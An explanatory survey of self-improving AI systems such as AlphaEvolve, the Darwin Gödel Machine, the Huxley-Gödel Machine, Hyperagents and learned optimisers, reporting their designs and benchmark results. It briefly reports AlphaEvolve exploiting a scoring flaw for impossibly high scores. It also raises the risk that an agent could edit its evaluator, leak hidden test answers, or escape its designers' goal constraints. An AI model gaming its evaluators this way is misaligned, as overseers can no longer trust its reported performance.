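Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%, sometimes very slightly. For example, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 67 problems and reported failures as well as successes. AlphaEvolve again rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved several.

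One problem is to find how flat a certain combination of a function with itself can be, on a scale that ends at 1. The record was 0.8892, and a quick run of AlphaEvolve raised it to 0.8962. Two mathematicians then independently reached 0.9016 with a gradient-based method. When AlphaEvolve ran for longer, it also found gradient methods, combined them with other tricks and reached 0.961.

AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on expert advice. In a problem about sets of whole numbers, it could not beat the record of 2.6571 (lower is better) until the team showed it code for a known construction, and then it reached 2.6390. In another problem, it improved sharply after the team told it how good a solution could be, but not how to find one. Georgiev and colleagues found that specialists in a problem always got better results from the system than non-specialists. They think it suits problems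 that the right combination of standard ideas could solve, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

The study also used proof, after the search had found a candidate. For a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work for infinitely many cases. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check line by line. In four and five dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. Proving a candidate after finding it by trial works when the result is a mathematical object with an exact definition, but it wouldn't help with a coding agent whose value depends on future users.

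Google has since put AlphaEvolve to wider use. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, in *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey*, the system raised five lower bounds on Ramsey numbers by one each. These numbers concern the patterns that any large enough network must contain. Google DeepMind's review of the first year, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a task that had taken people months, and that one of its circuit designs is part of Google's next generation of AI chips. The review gives few details of how these gains were measured.

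### How much of the machinery is necessary?

Other researchers soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve follows the published design, with islands and a MAP-Elites archive, and ShinkaEvolve adds a filter that rejects candidates too similar to earlier ones. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. These systems usually get each candidate from a single request to a model that can't run code. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) replaces that request with an agent that runs its own experiments before submitting a program for formal scoring.

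Simpler systems have also done well. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a single script that calls a model once per round and keeps no database of programs, and reports ten new records for $28. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares purpose-built systems with two plain methods on the same budget. One samples programs independently and takes the best, and the other shows the model some earlier programs that worked and asks for more. At least one of the two matched or beat the purpose-built system in every setting.

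Novikov and colleagues had reported that AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on two problems when every prompt started from the same initial program. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the second plain method also builds on earlier programs. Feeding results back to the model may well help, but the evidence for islands and elaborate archives is weaker. As with architecture search, much of the success may come from how people choose what the search can change and how to score the results.

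### The evaluator stays outside

AlphaEvolve depends on an automatic evaluator, partly because nobody could grade thousands of programs by hand. This dependence rules out problems that require laboratory work, unless a simulator can replace that work.

Language models make mistakes, and a loop that trusted a model's opinion of its own programs would build on those mistakes, so the loop runs the programs and uses the results instead. The model must also be unable to edit the evaluator, or the easiest way to raise the score would be to change the scoring. In *RadonBench* (2026), a geometry benchmark that uses OpenEvolve, the model may rewrite only four functions, and a separate evaluator recomputes the score of every answer.

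A system can still exploit flaws in an evaluator that it cannot edit. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve kept proposing highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores by exploiting the way the scoring code approximated integrals. The team concluded that they should have allowed only simple step functions.

Writing a good evaluator is therefore a large part of the work, and people do it. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months refining their goals and scores as early results exposed constraints they hadn't thought to state. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service that includes the models, database and prompt sampler, but customers are responsible for the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture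 of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

### Did AlphaEvolve improve itself?

Gemini generates AlphaEvolve's edits, and one of them made Gemini's training faster. Novikov and colleagues describe this as a new case of Gemini optimising its own training. It is fair to call this a loop, though a loose one, because people chose the kernel to optimise, wrote the evaluator and decided to install the result, and the search procedure did not change.

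The gain was also in speed, since the new rule changes how the kernel divides the multiplication and leaves the product the same. A Gemini model trained with it on the same data would be essentially the same, but training would finish about 1% sooner. AlphaEvolve's future proposals get better only if Google uses the saved computing time to train a better model, and even ten such gains in a row would make training only about 11% faster. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say one turn of this loop takes months. They suggest a more direct route, still a proposal in 2025, which is to train the next generation of models on what AlphaEvolve achieves so that the models can do more without the search.

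## How do agents that rewrite their own code work?

AlphaEvolve improves the programs that people give it, but it does not change its own search procedure, which Google DeepMind wrote. Earlier research tried to build systems that could revise their own procedures. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which stored its rules of thumb as small programs that it could modify and test. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules. A system without such a user needs another way to decide which of its changes to keep.

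### Keeping changes on their record

In the 1990s, before he designed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber developed the success-story algorithm. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner with a single life that collects rewards and can modify its own policy, the rules that determine its next action. It saves the old version before each change so that it can undo recent changes in reverse order. From time to time, it checks whether its average rate of reward since each change is higher than its average rate since the previous change. If it isn't, the learner undoes the later change.

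If R(t) is the total reward up to time t, and the surviving changes began at times t₁, t₂ and so on, then after every check

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Suppose a learner makes one change at step 400, when it has 40 points, and another at step 700, when it has 100. By step 1,000 it has 145 points. It has therefore earned 0.15 points a step since the second change (45 points in 300 steps) and 0.175 a step since the first (105 points in 600 steps). The learner undoes the second change because its rate since then is lower than its rate since the first. It keeps the first change because 0.175 is higher than its lifetime average of 0.145.

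The success-story algorithm counts time spent on learning against a change. It also credits the change with everything the learner earns later, so a change that only prepares the way for a better one can survive. A Gödel machine would prove in advance, through its target theorem, that a change is worth making. The success-story algorithm judges the change afterwards from a single stretch of experience, so a useless change can look good if the tasks happen to become easier after it. Schmidhuber and colleagues do not claim that the learner will find the best policy or improve at any particular speed. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber calls the proof-based design "theoretically much more powerful".

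In one experiment, the learner had to find programs that reached a series of increasingly difficult goals. One version of the algorithm kept only about 6% of the changes that an ordinary learning method made, and the learner needed 0.87 million steps instead of 1.82 million. Much of the benefit came from undoing changes that suited the previous goal too closely.

In another experiment, the learner's own policy generated the changes. It wrote programs in a language of seven simple instructions, one of which raised the probability of choosing a given instruction later. After about 100 million trials, it could calculate (x + y − z)⁸, a task for which random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials. This comparison favors the learner because the researchers first trained it on four easier functions. The learner modified itself often at first and much less towards the end, when it had little left to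 learn.

AERA, the architecture that Steunebrink was developing as a hedge, also judges its parts by performance. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe how it adds components as it learns and drops those that perform poorly. They promise only a best effort, because any physical system has limited time and knowledge. They also prevent it from rewriting the part that manages its goals, since it might then escape its designers' constraints. A Gödel machine has no such protected part. An AERA prototype learned to take part in live conversation with people by observing them.

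### Language models as proposers

Ren and colleagues argue that early self-improving systems couldn't scale because they had to search enormous spaces of low-level code or raw network weights. A language model avoids much of this search by proposing coherent edits, as one does in AlphaEvolve.

Zhang and colleagues compare three systems from 2024 and 2025 that use language models to rewrite their own code. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Eric Zelikman and others, has a meta-agent that generates agents for particular tasks, and it updates the meta-agent based on the quality of the agents' solutions. The Gödel Agent, by Xunjian Yin and others, is a single system that both solves the tasks and modifies itself. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), by Maxime Robeyns and others, is a coding agent that edits its own codebase.

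Zhang and colleagues object that in STOP and the Gödel Agent, the skills the system gains on its tasks may not be the ones it needs to rewrite itself. These skills overlap more in a coding agent, because editing its own code is a coding task. They built the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) on this assumption.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM starts with one simple coding agent, powered by a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). The agent has one tool that executes commands and another that views, creates and overwrites whole files. This agent and its descendants form the archive.

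Each round begins with the choice of a parent. If an agent has solved a share s of its tasks and has n working children, its weight is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents that the search has rarely used. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% and has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose it. An agent at 20% with nine children still has a weight of 0.005. Only an agent with a perfect score is excluded.

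The system then looks for something to improve, usually by giving a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the log from a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted repair and the hidden tests that the repair failed. o1 lists possible improvements, chooses one and writes it up as a feature request. It is instructed to propose a feature that would help on any software project. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had, but they see no fundamental obstacle to an agent diagnosing itself.

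The parent receives the request as an ordinary programming job, except that the code it has to change is its own. The changed version, called the child, then goes through the staged tests already described. The first 10 tasks only check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects, a child moves on to the full set of 200 tasks only if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive. Staging the tests saves money, since running 60 of these tasks costs about $350.

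The DGM archives any child agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. An agent's score only affects how often it becomes a parent.

### Eighty rounds

A run on SWE-bench Verified took 80 rounds, about two weeks and about $22,000. The best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. On the same tasks, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced scored 51.0%, though the best commercial agents did better. In a second experiment, on a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages called Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, though it was 38.0% on the 50 tasks that the loop used.

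Many of the improvements are easy to understand. One edit made the agent try again, up to three attempts in total, if its answer was empty or changed only test files. Another let it view selected lines of a file. A third replaced the command that overwrote whole files with one that swaps an exact piece of text and gives an error if that text appears more than once. Some later versions produced several solutions and used a language model to choose the best.

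Because o1 saw the hidden tests, an edit could have put their answers into the agent's code. The team read the logs and edits and found no sign of this. They also tested the final agents in conditions not used in the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the initial agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the initial agent.

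Changing the language model gave mixed results. On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than its predecessor with the initial scaffold, so the scaffold was probably holding it back. But the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the two Claude models' scores on that benchmark by only a little over one point each. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the SWE-bench results support this much better than the Polyglot results do.

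### Why it helped to keep worse agents

Two of the winning agent's ancestors, created at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only improvements would have rejected both, but this one continued from them and eventually produced an agent better than all its ancestors.

As in evolutionary search, a weaker version can lead to a better one. A new tool may bring little benefit until a later edit teaches the agent to use it well, and a good idea may be badly implemented at first. A small drop in score may also be due to chance, since the standard error on 60 tasks is about six percentage points for an agent that solves about 30% of them. The archive reduces the harm of wrongly rejecting an agent, because the system can return to it later.

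The team compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its parts. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50-task set.

| Version | Which agent makes the edit | Which agent it edits | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | The parent | Any in the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The parent | The best so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | The initial agent | Any in the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
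| No archive | The parent | The latest that works | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) without an archive barely improved on SWE-bench and made no progress on Polyglot. It builds each agent from the last one that works, so later agents inherit a bad edit. The success-story algorithm would have undone the edit, and the full DGM can branch from another agent in its archive.

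The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there is fairly stable. The SWE-bench results are less certain because the public logs, which Rong He (2026) reanalysed in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, contain only one run each for the full system, the fixed editor and the version without an archive. The fixed-editor and no-archive runs also cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much as the full run.

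### What the agent cannot edit

The agent can change its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model's weights, the benchmark, the rule for admitting agents to the archive or the formula for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could one day rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this out because of the computing power it would require.

People also influenced the proposals by writing o1's instructions, which include advice on designing tools. In some SWE-bench rounds, the system skipped the failed task and assigned a goal the designers wrote, such as reducing the number of empty answers.

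Some agents do edit their weights. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes one that often began its replies by restating what "the user" wanted, and these replies tended to exceed the length limit. The end of a cut-off reply entered the next prompt as if it were the agent's last action, which led to more cut-off replies. The agent found a pattern in its model's internal activity and used it to adjust the weights of one layer so that fewer replies began that way. Afterwards it needed about 8% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per episode. Each night it confirms its changes with another run on 256 tasks, so this loop also relies on a test.

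### Self-improvement or search?

Zhang and colleagues believe that the DGM's gains compound because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. The fixed-editor comparison fits that explanation. The DGM may instead mostly search among scaffolds, using a language model to generate variations and the benchmark to select from them.

Rong He first tested whether the edits respond to the failures that prompt them. The DGM picks the failed task at random, so if the log guides the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failures. Across 145 edits, the children solved 8.3% of the tasks that prompted the edits and 11.6% of the other failures, a difference that chance could explain. The test would very probably have detected a 10-point advantage for the chosen task. The logs could still be useful, since o1's instructions ask for general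 improvements. Three different failures in two projects led to the same proposal, an editor that can change a range of lines.

Basing a change on a specific failure doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In an experiment by Rong He, a small language model revised its own instructions after seeing one of its mistakes. The revisions often fixed that mistake, but they lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, largely because many rewrote a line that kept answers short and in the right format. When the researcher first planted faulty rules in the instructions, the revisions raised the score by 5.4 points on average. Self-editing helps more easily when there is an obvious fault to remove, as there was in the whole-file editor of the DGM's initial agent.

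The DGM's edits were also close to neutral on average. In the SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Rong He simulated a version in which edits helped and harmed equally on average but varied as much as the real ones. The best simulated agent reached a median of 51% through selection alone, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection can raise scores this way because children inherit most of their parent's ability, and the parent-selection rule favours children whose edits happened to help. The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it shows only that selection could have produced the result.

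Self-editing did have one benefit in the logs. Agents that edited themselves produced working children more often, although the gain from an edit did not increase with the parent's score. On SWE-bench, 49% of their attempts yielded a working agent, against 33% for the fixed editor. The fixed editor's rate fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second, while the self-editing rate rose from 43% to 55%. Perhaps the initial agent, which could only overwrite whole files, became worse at editing code as that code diverged from its own. If so, self-editing helped mainly by keeping the editing agent able to produce working children, which gave the search more candidates.

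*SelfSearch* (2026) reports a smaller effect in another system of this kind. Keeping the initial agent as the editor lowered the average success rate on SWE-bench Verified by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model. Removing the records of earlier editing sessions lowered it by 2.1 and 2.9 points respectively, so in that system the agent's access to its own history mattered about as much as its ability to change its editor.

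## Does a higher benchmark score make an agent better at improving itself?

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is more likely to choose agents with high benchmark scores as parents for new versions, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always modifies its best-scoring version so far. Both assume that agents that solve more coding tasks will also make better changes to themselves.

A higher coding score plausibly makes an agent better at improving itself, because editing its own program is a coding task. But the skills don't overlap completely, because a benchmark task describes the fault, while an agent improving itself also needs an idea of what is worth changing. In the DGM, that idea comes mostly from o1, which works under fixed instructions.

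The assumption that a higher score makes an agent better at improving itself is much weaker outside coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues note that an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. They tested the original DGM on predicting whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. Over five runs, its median score on held-out papers was 0.0 (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 0.510). After they rewrote its fixed instructions for this task, the median rose to 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650).

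### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang and colleagues built a system that judges an agent by its descendants. They named it the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is

CMP(a) = expected true score of the agent finally chosen from a's clade,

if the search continues until its budget runs out. A mediocre agent can therefore have a high CMP if its descendants do well.

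Nobody can observe this quantity during a search, so the HGM estimates it by pooling the test results of an agent and all its descendants so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks passed in a's clade / tasks attempted in a's clade.

Suppose agent A passed 30 of 60 tasks, and its three children passed 20, 22 and 24 of 60. Agent B passed 24, but its children passed 30, 33 and 33. A's clade passed 96 of 240 tasks, or 40%, and B's passed 120 of 240, or 50%. A rule based on the agents' own scores would favor A, but the HGM favors B.

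The estimate is an average, but the definition concerns the best agent at the end. To reduce the mismatch, the HGM gives more tests to agents that are doing well, so their results carry more weight in the average.

The HGM chooses which agent to edit by Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the clade's results, and it edits the agent with the highest draw. (The range is a Beta distribution whose two parameters are one plus the passes and one plus the failures.) This gives an agent a chance even if its clade has a low estimate because of bad luck in a few tests. Between A and B alone, A's draw would beat B's about once in 70 times. If the same percentages came from only 60 tests each, the ranges would be wider, and A would win about once in seven. As the budget runs down, the system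 artificially narrows the ranges, so it explores early and later concentrates on the agents with the highest estimates.

The DGM tests each new child on a fixed batch of tasks before doing anything else, whereas the HGM tests one agent on one task at a time. The HGM chooses which agent to test with the same kind of sampling, applied to each agent's own results. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests this allows about 55 agents, with an average of 15 tests each. An agent that fails its first nine tasks will probably get few more tests.

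### How well does the estimate predict?

Wang and colleagues used the finished search trees to compare the ways of judging agents. They took the highest measured success rate among each agent's descendants and calculated how closely each method's predictions correlated with these rates (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). For SICA and the DGM, the prediction was the agent's own score. For the HGM, it was the pooled rate, excluding the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant, because including them would have made the test circular. The weighted figures count a prediction more if it rests on more tests.

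| Correlation with the best descendant's score | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

So an agent's own score is a weak guide to how its descendants will score, and the pooled estimate did better in every row. The size of the difference is less certain, because Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs and each method made its predictions on a tree it had grown itself. The HGM also edits agents with high estimates more often, so they have more descendants. The highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, so some correlation would appear even if all the agents were equally good.

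Metaproductivity also mixes an agent's skill at its tasks with its skill at improving itself. If an agent solves 50% of its tasks and its edits neither help nor harm on average, its descendants will solve about 50% too. Its CMP will be higher than that of a 30% agent whose edits usually help a little, although the second agent is better at improving itself. Ranking the first agent higher makes sense if the aim is to finish with the best possible agent, but a high CMP doesn't show that an agent has become better at improving itself.

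Wang and colleagues then gave each method 800 tests, the same initial agent and the same language models.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests. The HGM's lead over the DGM on that benchmark is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. Its saving in processor time is much larger, but a lot of it probably comes from scheduling, because the HGM starts a new job whenever a processor becomes free.

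In a longer run of 8,000 tests, the HGM raised an agent's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent, so the improvement carried over to new tasks. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6%, which is one task fewer than the HGM's agent.

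### How much of the Gödel machine remains?

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true CMP of every agent could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. Their theorem rests on four main assumptions, each of which removes a difficulty that the original machine had to deal with:

- Only the final agent counts. The original machine earns rewards throughout its life, so a slow search costs it something.
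- Trials are repeatable, meaning that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test happens or what came before. The original has only one life.
- Proofs are free, whereas the original has to pay for its search.
- Each self-modification costs exactly one unit of a known budget. In the original, a change may take any amount of time, and the proof has to account for it.

The proof relies on the simplified setting, in which the machine holds one parent and one child and has to continue from one of them. It can't return to the other, so the final agent must come from the clade of the one it chooses. The value of choosing an agent is therefore its CMP, and the best policy is to adopt the child if its CMP is higher than the parent's. As in the original design, the comparison covers all the changes that might follow.

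The true CMP is hard to know because it depends on how every later round would turn out. The HGM estimates it with a pooled average of results so far, and the theorem sets no limit on the resulting errors. The theorem's assumptions also only partly match the experiments. Assuming repeatable trials is reasonable when the language model is frozen and the test environment can be reset. But the theorem also assumes that judging an agent uses none of the budget, while the experiments measure their budget in the tests used to judge agents. The HGM shares the Gödel machine's aim of valuing a change by everything that follows from it, but it has no protection against wrongly accepting a change.

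### Letting the agent rewrite its improver

*Hyperagents* changes who writes the instructions for improvement, whereas the HGM changes how a search chooses parents. It starts with a deliberately crude system, made up of a task agent that makes one call to a language model and a meta agent whose only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can read earlier versions and their results, and it can rewrite itself.

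Zhang and colleagues ran this system for 100 rounds on two tasks at once, predicting paper acceptances and writing reward functions that teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. The median score on held-out papers reached 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750), and the median on the robot task rose from 0.060 to 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436). When the meta agent was fixed in its initial form, the medians were 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) on papers and 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) on the robot task. The system with an editable meta agent also had higher medians than the DGM with hand-written instructions for these tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant. It did about as well as the original DGM on the coding benchmark Polyglot, where the skills for solving tasks and editing agents already overlap.

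The initial agent scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers weren't in the required format, so the evaluator marked them all wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure and accept that part of the early improvement came from learning the required format. That part may be large. One version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent could score about 0.5 by giving the same valid answer to every paper.

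### Does a better improver carry over to new tasks?

To measure the improver separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement-at-50. They take a meta agent and a task agent, and let the meta agent produce up to 50 new task agents from the original one and its descendants. The meta agent itself stays fixed. They select the best result on validation tasks and calculate

improvement-at-50 = test score of the selected agent − test score of the original task agent.

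One hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs was moved to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each was chosen by how much its descendants improved on its own score on average, with gains that took more generations counting for less. Unlike CMP, this criterion doesn't reward an agent just for starting with a high score.

| What the new run started with | Median improvement-at-50 | 95% interval |
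|---|---|---|
| Initial meta agent and task agent | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Agents from the hand-customised DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.010 |
| Transferred task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Transferred meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Whole transferred hyperagent | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which is good evidence that it had learned something useful beyond its original tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to features such as score tracking and permanent memory. In one run, the memory recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that version 66 had gone to the other extreme, accepting 94% of papers. The meta agent then wrote stricter criteria for rejection.

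As in paper review, however, the starting score was 0.0 because the answers were badly formatted. The initial meta agent seldom fixed this in 50 attempts, so the large difference partly reflects how reliably each improver can get a task agent to produce valid answers. When Zhang and colleagues started from a working grader designed by people, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

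The advantage also shrank over time. When the meta agents could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720) and the initial one 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680), a difference that was not statistically significant. A learned improver seems to produce a decent agent sooner, but there is little evidence that it eventually produces a better one. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

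### Making edits and benefiting from them

If solving tasks and improving agents are separate abilities, a stronger language model might not write better edits either. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* by using one model to solve tasks and another to edit the scaffold, which they call the harness. They compared seven models on three benchmarks. The editing model could change written procedures called skills and, on one benchmark, also prompts and memories.

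The quality of the edits hardly depended on the strength of the model that wrote them. The average gains from the best and worst editors differed by at most 3.1 percentage points on any benchmark. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest gain on one benchmark, 3.8 points against 2.3 for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. In one task that Lin and colleagues examined closely, both models wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and the agent succeeded with either version.

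The benefit from an edit depended much more on the model using it. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a base of 20.7%, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained only 4.4 points from 3.6%, and Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 points from 74.2%. Strong models had less room to improve, and the weakest often failed to use the new material. On the benchmark designed around skills, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its attempts, compared with 96% for Opus 4.6, and usually didn't follow the skill after loading it.

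There are two reasons to be careful with the finding about edits. First, Lin and colleagues scored each editor by the average gain of three task agents. On SWE-bench Verified, two of those agents, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, had little room to improve regardless of the editor, so a better editor would have been hard to distinguish. Second, writing down a procedure is easier than building a new tool, as the DGM's agents have to do. Which models benefit most is also unsettled, since *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites a study in which the weakest model benefited most.

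### Can a prompt optimiser learn from experience?

The memory in *Hyperagents* suggests that an improver gets better by keeping a record of what it has tried. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tests a similar idea in a harder setting, where the agent meets each task only once. The thesis compares Agentic Context Engineering, a method that turns an agent's experience into a growing playbook of advice, with two variants in which the optimiser that writes the playbook also has its own memory.

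Neither variant reliably beat its baseline on AppWorld, a benchmark of related tasks with recurring interfaces. In an experiment with a smaller model, the optimiser with a memory wrote a much longer playbook and the agent did worse. This doesn't contradict the *Hyperagents* result, because a hyperagent can compare many versions on the same tasks and record in its memory which change helped. An agent that sees each task once has much less evidence about which changes help.

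Hu then moved to Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark, where even the original method gave no consistent improvement over agents that didn't adapt. To find out why, Hu audited 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also showed a clear fault in the agent. Hu picked tasks with many failures, so these figures don't measure how common such problems are across the benchmark. But an improver with a good memory can still go wrong on tasks like these, because a failure caused by a faulty test may offer no useful lesson to store.

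## Can the learning algorithm itself be learned?

A hyperagent can rewrite its own instructions for improvement, but its language model stays frozen. People designed the algorithm that trained the model's weights, which was gradient descent or one of its refinements. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, automates part of that design work.

### A loop around a loop

Meta-learning uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model by applying an update rule many times:

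new weights = old weights + f(gradient, state; φ).

The state is the information the rule keeps from earlier steps, and φ is the set of numbers that define the rule. In basic gradient descent, f is −η × gradient, so φ is just the step size η. Adam is a hand-designed rule from 2014 that is still common in large training runs. It keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of the step. In a learned optimiser, f is a small neural network and φ is that network's weights.

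The outer loop improves φ. It runs the inner loop with the current rule, measures how well training went, and shifts φ in the direction that would have made training go better.

In the earlier example, the loss was 2w², w started at 1, and one step with η = 0.1 lowered the loss to 0.72. For any η, the loss after one step is 2(1 − 4η)². The slope of this in η is −16(1 − 4η), which is −9.6 at η = 0.1, so a larger step would have been better. If the outer loop has a step size of 0.01, it raises η to 0.196, and the next inner run ends with a loss of 0.09. After a few more rounds, η settles near 0.25, the value that reaches the minimum in one step.

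This η suits only the loss it was tuned on. On the steeper loss 5w², a step size of 0.25 multiplies w by −1.5 at every step, so the loss keeps growing. The descent lemma predicts this failure, because it limits the step size for this loss to 0.2. When f is a neural network, there is usually no such lemma, and the evidence for the rule is that it worked on the tasks people tried. A person also had to choose the example's outer step size of 0.01.

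The outer slope is hard to calculate when there are thousands of inner steps, because tracing the effect of φ back through every step tends to give values that explode or vanish. Many researchers therefore use evolution strategies, which add a small random change to φ, subtract the same change from the original φ, train with each version and compare the results. Averaging the comparisons over many random changes shows which way to move φ, but each comparison takes two full or partial training runs.

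### Learned optimisers from 2016 to 2022

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues used a small network with a memory as the update rule. They applied the same network to each of the model's weights separately, so one rule could train models of different sizes. They trained the update rule itself with Adam.

One such rule was developed on runs of 100 steps, each training a tiny classifier of handwritten digits. On new runs it clearly beat four hand-designed optimisers, including Adam, even though each had a tuned step size. It still won with runs of 200 steps, a classifier twice as wide or a second layer. But it failed with a different activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reported that the loss rose dramatically on much longer runs.

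Metz, Harrison and colleagues at Google (2022) then tried to solve the problem with scale. In *VeLO*, they trained an optimiser on a huge, varied set of automatically generated small learning tasks. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), with between 1,000 and 4,000 chips running for about four weeks. For each block of the model's weights, a larger network takes summary statistics, the training loss and the share of training completed as inputs, and sets the weights of a tiny network that calculates the update for each individual weight. The user doesn't choose a step size but must state in advance how many steps training will take.

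The team tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough to run on one chip in under an hour. It beat Adam with a tuned step size on all of them. On about half the tasks, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss, and on 14% it would have needed more than 16 times as many. A single run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of a strong hand-designed optimiser on more than 85% of the tasks.

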